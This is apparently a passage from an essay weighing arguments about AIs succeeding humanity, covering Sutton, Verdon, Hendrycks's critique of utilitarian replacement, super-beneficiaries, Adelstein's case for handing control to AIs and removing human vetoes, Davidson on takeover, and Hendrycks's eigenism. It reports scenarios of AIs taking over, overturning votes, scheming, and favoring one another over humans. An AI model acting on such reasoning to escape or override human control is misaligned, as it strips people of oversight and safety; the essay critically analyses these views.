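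Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good. But he warned against feeling entitled to it because "we are here first", and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one particular way. He said that different people want different futures and will come into conflict if each tries to impose one. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He accepted that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important.

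This is Sutton's best answer to the charge of malicious use, because releasing an uncontrolled AI would impose a change on everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with his other views. In Shanghai in 2023, he told people not to resist, which leaves them little room to decline. Torres asserts, without citing a survey, that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want a superintelligence to take over. If that's even roughly true, a voluntary succession won't happen any time soon, and Sutton didn't say what should happen if most people refuse.

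Sutton makes another argument that is relevant to Hendrycks's theory of natural selection, though Sutton didn't present it as a reply. He sees AI as part of a great transition from things that replicate to things that somebody designs. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, he told Patel, but they will understand the intelligence they design. Future AIs may not replicate at all, because AIs will design other AIs.

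Natural selection could work on AI systems even if nothing makes copies. Lewontin's conditions require only that new systems resemble successful old ones, and designed systems can do that too. Sutton himself also expects copying. He predicts that an AI will send out copies of itself to learn things and report back, and he warns that their information might contain viruses or "hidden goals" that change the original. Hendrycks would call such information selfish, since it spreads while harming its host.

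Sutton also objects to the remedies that worried people propose. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralized cooperation, among AIs as among people. Hendrycks and colleagues share some of his concern. They warn that a government trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands could create a permanent totalitarian regime and lock in today's moral mistakes. They still want the most dangerous systems either not to exist or to be controlled by a democratically accountable body. Sutton prefers cooperation, but he doesn't answer Hendrycks's doubt that people would have much to offer AIs in return.

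### Does e/acc want humans replaced?

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defended Verdon, calling it a smear to say that people like him would be fine with a murderous AI. According to the commenter, Verdon has said he doesn't think AI would kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. Another commenter read a disputed tweet of his as "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction". The podcaster Lex Fridman, introducing an interview with Verdon (transcribed in LZN, 2026), likewise described e/acc as a movement that considers rapid technological progress the best ethical choice for humanity.

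If the first commenter reports him correctly, Verdon cares what the successors are like and would count a galaxy of unconscious machines as a loss. That answers part of the "might makes right" charge, but it doesn't protect humans. If AIs killed everyone and ten conscious machines replaced each person, the world would contain more consciousness than before. Verdon believes that conscious minds will outcompete the rest, but someone who doesn't share that belief can't assume that a world without consciousness won't come about just because it would be worse.

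Verdon debated the AI-safety advocate Connor Leahy about where technology should go. A commenter on *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a LessWrong account of the debate, quoted the phrase "entities that are most inclined towards growth" and replied that such an entity is called "cancer", which tends to kill its host. This is close to Hendrycks's complaint about fitness. An accelerationist could answer that civilizations also grow, and that growth has made people healthier and richer. But this justifies growth by the health and wealth it produces, so growth that produced neither would need another defense.

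Verdon has also argued about who should have AI. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview on AI safety and decentralization, includes in its title the question of whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", by analogy with the American right to bear arms. Spreading powerful AI widely would make it harder for a government or company to monopolize it, which also worries Hendrycks. But it would increase the number of people who could release something dangerous. In the earlier example, increasing the number of people with access from 1,000 to 5,000 would raise the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year from 63% to over 99%. Wide access might still be safer if it gave defenders AIs strong enough to stop the attack, but that depends on whether defense is easier than attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think attackers have the advantage in engineered pandemics.

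## The utilitarian route to replacement, and Hendrycks's alternative

Hendrycks thinks humanity has more to fear from compassionate people than from accelerationists. His 2026 essay in AI Frontiers is mainly about total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing across all sentient beings. He thinks many people shaping AI at the leading companies hold or lean toward this theory. He argues that in a world with sentient AIs, it could entail "a suicidal level of compassion".

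In his 2023 paper on natural selection, Hendrycks warned against AIs that follow utilitarianism and proposed a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories have delegates and no single theory dictates the decision. In the 2026 essay, he extends the worry to the people who build the AIs.

### From impartiality to replacement

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The right action is the one that leads to the greatest sum of wellbeing.
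2. Equal wellbeing counts equally, whatever kind of being has it. This is species impartiality.
3. AIs are sentient, or will be.
4. AIs could greatly outnumber humans, and each could get more pleasure from a watt of power than a human does.
5. Resources that keep humans alive could support AIs instead.
6. So the best outcome would give AIs all the resources and leave none for humans.

The third premise is the least certain. Hendrycks says AI models are starting to behave as if they feel pain and pleasure, but he admits there is no conclusive proof. Even a small chance that AIs have feelings could be enough for the utilitarian argument. Suppose AIs would outnumber humans 1,000 to one, and there is a 1% chance that they feel anything. If each would be as happy as a human in that case, their expected wellbeing would be ten times humanity's.

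The same doubt gives a utilitarian a strong reason to wait. In that example, there is a 99% chance that replacing humans with AIs would eliminate human wellbeing and put nothing in its place. Waiting to find out would sacrifice little if Hendrycks is right that delay loses at most a few galaxies a year.

Hendrycks describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, as "utilitarian-aligned". In the thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* on the movement's forum, commenters gave other reasons why a utilitarian might side with humans. For instance, AIs might suffer more than they enjoy, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't maximize anybody's wellbeing. But these reasons depend on how AIs turn out. Another forum post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, accepts that consistent utilitarians would have "no inherent preference for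 a future dominated by biological humans", but argues that extinction would still be a disaster for the people alive at the time. Total utilitarianism counts that harm too, but enough happy AIs could outweigh it.

Hendrycks is right that utilitarianism could favor replacement. But one commenter in the thread complained that he "essentially assumes impartial utilitarianism must be wrong" because he dislikes the conclusion. The commenter pointed out that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked too.

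Philosophers often reject a principle because of what it implies, and most people are surer that wiping out humanity would be wrong than they are of any moral theory. But humans who reject species impartiality are, like the slave owners, judging a principle that threatens their own position. Page's reported charge of speciesism appealed to the same principle. Hendrycks has one argument against impartiality that doesn't involve AI, which is that it can't easily justify parents caring more about their own children than about strangers. As he acknowledges, utilitarians can reply that this favoritism has good effects, though few parents would give that as their reason.

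### Utility monsters and a sliver for humans

Critics of utilitarianism have long imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the world with digital minds*, consider whether AIs could make this a practical problem. They call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and define them as "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" (quoted in a forum wiki entry, *Super-beneficiaries*). One reason to expect such beings, according to the entry, is that digital hardware runs millions of times faster than neurons.

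Hendrycks says Shulman and Bostrom chose the name "super-beneficiaries" to make the idea more palatable. The abstract of their 2020 draft did still refer to "utility monsters", while the published one refers to digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". They also write that total wellbeing would be much greater if super-beneficiaries populated the world "rather than life as we know it". Hendrycks takes this as a sign that they are comfortable surrendering the future to AIs, which is less fair, because the sentence is a claim about a total. People who reject utilitarianism can agree with it, and his own fourth premise is much the same.

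As Hendrycks describes it, they propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. He compares this to keeping humans in a terrarium. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that humans might accept such a split because a world with huge numbers of digital minds would produce far more. If the economy grew a millionfold, for example, 0.01% of it would be 100 times everything humanity produces today. Utilitarians might accept the split as a hedge in case their moral theory is mistaken.

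Hendrycks answers that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs. A strict total utilitarian would make that choice, and would also see a small gain in taking back the last 0.01%. But someone who accepts the split because utilitarianism might be false is no longer a strict total utilitarian.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem, which Hendrycks doesn't discuss. According to *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, "most reasonable views are in fact susceptible" to some degree, because such AIs could have stronger claims to state aid and scarce resources even if nobody violated anyone's rights. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper fails to distinguish AIs that each outweigh a human from AIs that do so only in large numbers. The second case may be harder for non-utilitarians.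 Ten billion AIs with ordinary feelings and one vote each could outvote humanity, and people could give them the vote simply because they believe in equality.

Hendrycks also says that people at Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished x-risk, a threat to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AIs, from hx-risk, a threat to humans in particular. If AIs replaced humanity and lived blissfully, that would be a catastrophe only in the hx-risk sense. Hendrycks thinks the distinction plays down human extinction. It could, but a separate name for the threat to humans is also useful to people who want to prevent it. We can't tell from the vocabulary alone which risk its users cared about more.

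### Are utilitarians the greater threat?

Hendrycks fears utilitarians more than accelerationists because utilitarian thinking seems more common among AI leaders and because it sounds kind, so utilitarians can promote it openly.

For the first, Hendrycks relies on Critch's estimate that about 10% of people who work in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, compared with 5% who would accept it because they expect AIs to be fitter. These figures cover AI professionals in general, so they don't show what leaders think. Believing that AIs will be morally better also isn't the same as being a total utilitarian. Someone could think humans are too cruel to deserve the planet without believing that we should maximize total happiness.

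Critch described a likely basis for such numbers in his October 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. These conversations are evidence, but the people a worried researcher talks to are not a random sample of AI developers.

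His upper figure of 10% covers every motive, but the two estimates in the essay add up to 15%. His examples of motives include selfishness, shortsightedness, hatred of humanity, love for an AI partner and seeing AIs as humanity's children, but not utilitarianism. Neither the figure nor the list supports a two-to-one ratio of utilitarians to accelerationists.

Hendrycks's other evidence is the influence of effective altruists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organizations, is a strategist at Anthropic. Hendrycks says that effective altruists have favored one another in hiring and hold the main leadership positions on AI alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If so, they have a lot of power over AIs' values. But a forum commenter described the movement as concerned about human extinction "almost obsessively so", and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the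 people he names would endorse extinction.

Hendrycks's point about openness is plausible, since few people would object to a colleague who wants more happiness in the world. But openness also lets critics like him argue back.

### Endorsing extinction, risking it, and handing over control

Hendrycks's case therefore depends on people who would risk human extinction without wanting it. He imagines a democratic vote to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might see this as "lock-in", a permanent fixing of today's values, and release AIs capable of overturning the vote. He offers no example of anyone planning this, but he quotes two people who have written favorably about AIs being in control.

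One is the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), he argues that AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and quicker than people, and that humans left in charge would probably miss most of the future's potential value. Hendrycks quotes him accurately but leaves out his conditions. Adelstein would first want strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They would also need stable preferences, a talent for philosophy, a willingness to change their minds and a record of good decisions in low-stakes roles, such as running a company. Humans could keep the solar system, and an early handover should include a legal way to reverse it. One route he favors is giving AIs political rights.

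Other passages in the article support Hendrycks better than the ones he quotes. Adelstein says the best future "involves us being disempowered in some sense". He compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He argues that for every human who loses a say, billions of digital minds could benefit, and that this would outweigh the loss. Someone who reasons this way might also accept some risk that the AIs wouldn't leave humans the solar system.

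Adelstein also proposes a moral parliament. If there are no objective moral truths, he wants AIs to act as if rival moral theories held seats in proportion to the support each would have among humans after ideal reflection. He and Hendrycks could agree on much of this, but they disagree about whether humans should keep the power to overrule the result.

The other is Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought. The essay quotes the phrase "humans suck" from *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, which Davidson posted as rough notes in January 2025. In the next sentence, he explains that people fall far short of their own moral standards. He was asking whether a person who seized the world with AI's help would be worse than an AI that seized it alone, and he leaned toward yes, partly because people who grab power tend to be ruthless. A revised version, Forethought's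 *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, drops the phrase and calls AI takeover "a serious risk". Both versions include among the drawbacks of human rule that some humans may not care about human extinction.

Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson's comparison is with a single human ruler, not with democracy. That makes the article weak evidence that utilitarians would overturn a democratic vote.

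Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence a severe "insider threat". He suggests that once AIs can do most AI research, the US government might block that influence inside AI companies. Officials would then have to decide which moral beliefs are unacceptable. In 2023, he and his co-authors warned that a government in control of AI could lock in today's moral mistakes. Strict controls on who can release a powerful AI would stop his imagined utilitarian without the need to ask about anyone's beliefs.

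### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative is eigenism. An eigenist takes each being's wellbeing, multiplies it by that being's connectedness to the eigenist, and adds up the results:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is wellbeing, and c is connectedness, the share of the agent's identity pattern (its memories, values, habits and relationships) that the other being carries. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it, so a thousand identical copies count for no more in total than one.

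For an egoist, c is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else. If c is the same for every being, the formula ranks outcomes as total utilitarianism does. Hendrycks puts ordinary people between these two cases. In his illustrative estimates, a person's connectedness is 0.577 to themselves, 0.093 to a spouse, 0.085 to an only child, 0.020 to a best friend and less than a trillionth to a foreign stranger. A parent in a burning building can therefore save their own child instead of two strangers without doing anything wrong.

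Hendrycks also applies the formula to communities, whose pattern consists of shared laws, history and trust. Suppose 100 humans carry the whole of a community's pattern, and the choice is whether to replace them with 10,000 AIs:

| | Wellbeing each | Connectedness each | Plain total | Eigenist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 8 | 0.01 | 800 | 8 |
| 10,000 unfamiliar AIs | 5 | 0.00001 | 50,000 | 0.5 |
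| 10,000 unfamiliar, blissful AIs | 100 | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 AIs that carry the whole pattern | 50 | 0.0001 | 500,000 | 50 |

In the first comparison, a utilitarian would choose the AIs and an eigenist would keep the humans, which is the result Hendrycks wants. In the last two rows, the eigenist would choose the AIs too.

The blissful AIs carry only a tenth of the pattern, but they win because they are more than ten times as happy as the humans. Hendrycks has a proof that seems to rule out something like this. He considers adding M newcomers to a community of N people, where the newcomers share only a generic fraction g of its pattern, such as a common language. The community's score then changes by about

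ΔS ≈ M/(N + M) × g × (w_new − w_old)

M/(N + M) never exceeds 1, however large M becomes, so numbers alone can't overwhelm the community. The change is negative if the newcomers are less happy than the existing members and positive if they are happier, and the formula doesn't limit how happy they can be. So the proof covers vast numbers of barely happy AIs but not the utility monster.

Hendrycks discusses the utility monster separately. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human can feel. He says no, because the machine has no connection to the city. This reasoning works only if the connection is exactly zero, since enough euphoria would make up for a very weak connection.

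The last row is harder for Hendrycks, because those AIs have inherited everything his theory values in the community. He says he isn't proposing to replace embodied people with simulations. He argues that a living person is the densest carrier of their own pattern, so a community should protect existing people and keep copies only as a safety net. That is a good reason if copies are imperfect, but the example assumes they are perfect. Since Hendrycks identifies a person with a pattern rather than a body, he would have to say that the community had survived. The people Torres describes who hope to upload their minds could agree with him.

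He also offers an optional version of the formula that gives extra protection to beings who are hard to replace. That version wouldn't help here, because anyone with a perfect copy is easy to replace.

### Would an eigenist AI protect humans?

Hendrycks means eigenism to apply to AIs as well as people, and says it generalizes kin selection. Connectedness takes the place of relatedness in Hamilton's rule. In 2023 he argued that kinship would lead AIs to favor one another over humans. Under eigenism, an AI without close human ties would be *right* to do so.

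Hendrycks's solution is "identity engineering", in which each AI would build up a long, private history with a particular person, so that losing the person would mean losing part of itself. He thinks a single model that serves hundreds of millions of people in much the same way is dangerous because it has almost no connection to any of them. The leading chatbots fit that description, so by his own account, teaching them eigenism in their current form would be a bad idea. He would restrict AIs' autonomy until they had become part of society.

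Close ties also make the AI's wellbeing count for more. Hendrycks gives a sentient companion AI a connectedness of 0.070. If only the person or the AI could survive, and the AI was more than about eight times as happy, then under the formula the person should save the AI.

### Adelstein's objections

Adelstein rejects eigenism in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He thinks similarity has no moral importance in itself, so a shared favorite color is no reason to care more about someone. He also says people should help a wife or child for that person's own sake, whereas eigenism makes such help an extended form of self-interest. Hendrycks can answer part of this, because his estimates give most weight to shared time, conversations and projects, so an adopted child becomes closely connected by growing up in the family. Hendrycks says shared race gives people "negligible" reasons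 for concern, while Adelstein thinks it should give them none.

The objection about copies is more serious for a theory designed with AIs in mind. Hendrycks likens deleting redundant copies of an AI to closing browser tabs. Adelstein replies that if copies split a fixed amount of concern, torturing 10 billion copies of one person could matter less than mild discomfort for a person with no copies. Software is easy to copy, so an AI company could face a case like this.

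Adelstein also imagines a world where everyone is miserable, and somebody adds a large number of people who are slightly less miserable. If existing people are at −10 and the newcomers at −9, the change in Hendrycks's equation is positive, so creating more misery counts as an improvement as long as it raises the average.

Adelstein's best-known figure is that, under eigenism, a person matters 360 billion times more to themselves than a foreign stranger does. He may have used an earlier set of estimates, because the ones above give about 900 billion. A forum commenter calculated that the family dog has about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. An only child has about twelve times the weight of all strangers on Earth combined.

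Hendrycks warns that these numbers are illustrative. He adds that people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from living in a society that condemns cruelty. But on this account, the case against killing a stranger depends largely on what the killer and the killer's circle would lose. Most people would say the main reason not to kill a stranger is the stranger's own life. This is a problem for Hendrycks, who recommends eigenism because it tracks commonsense morality.
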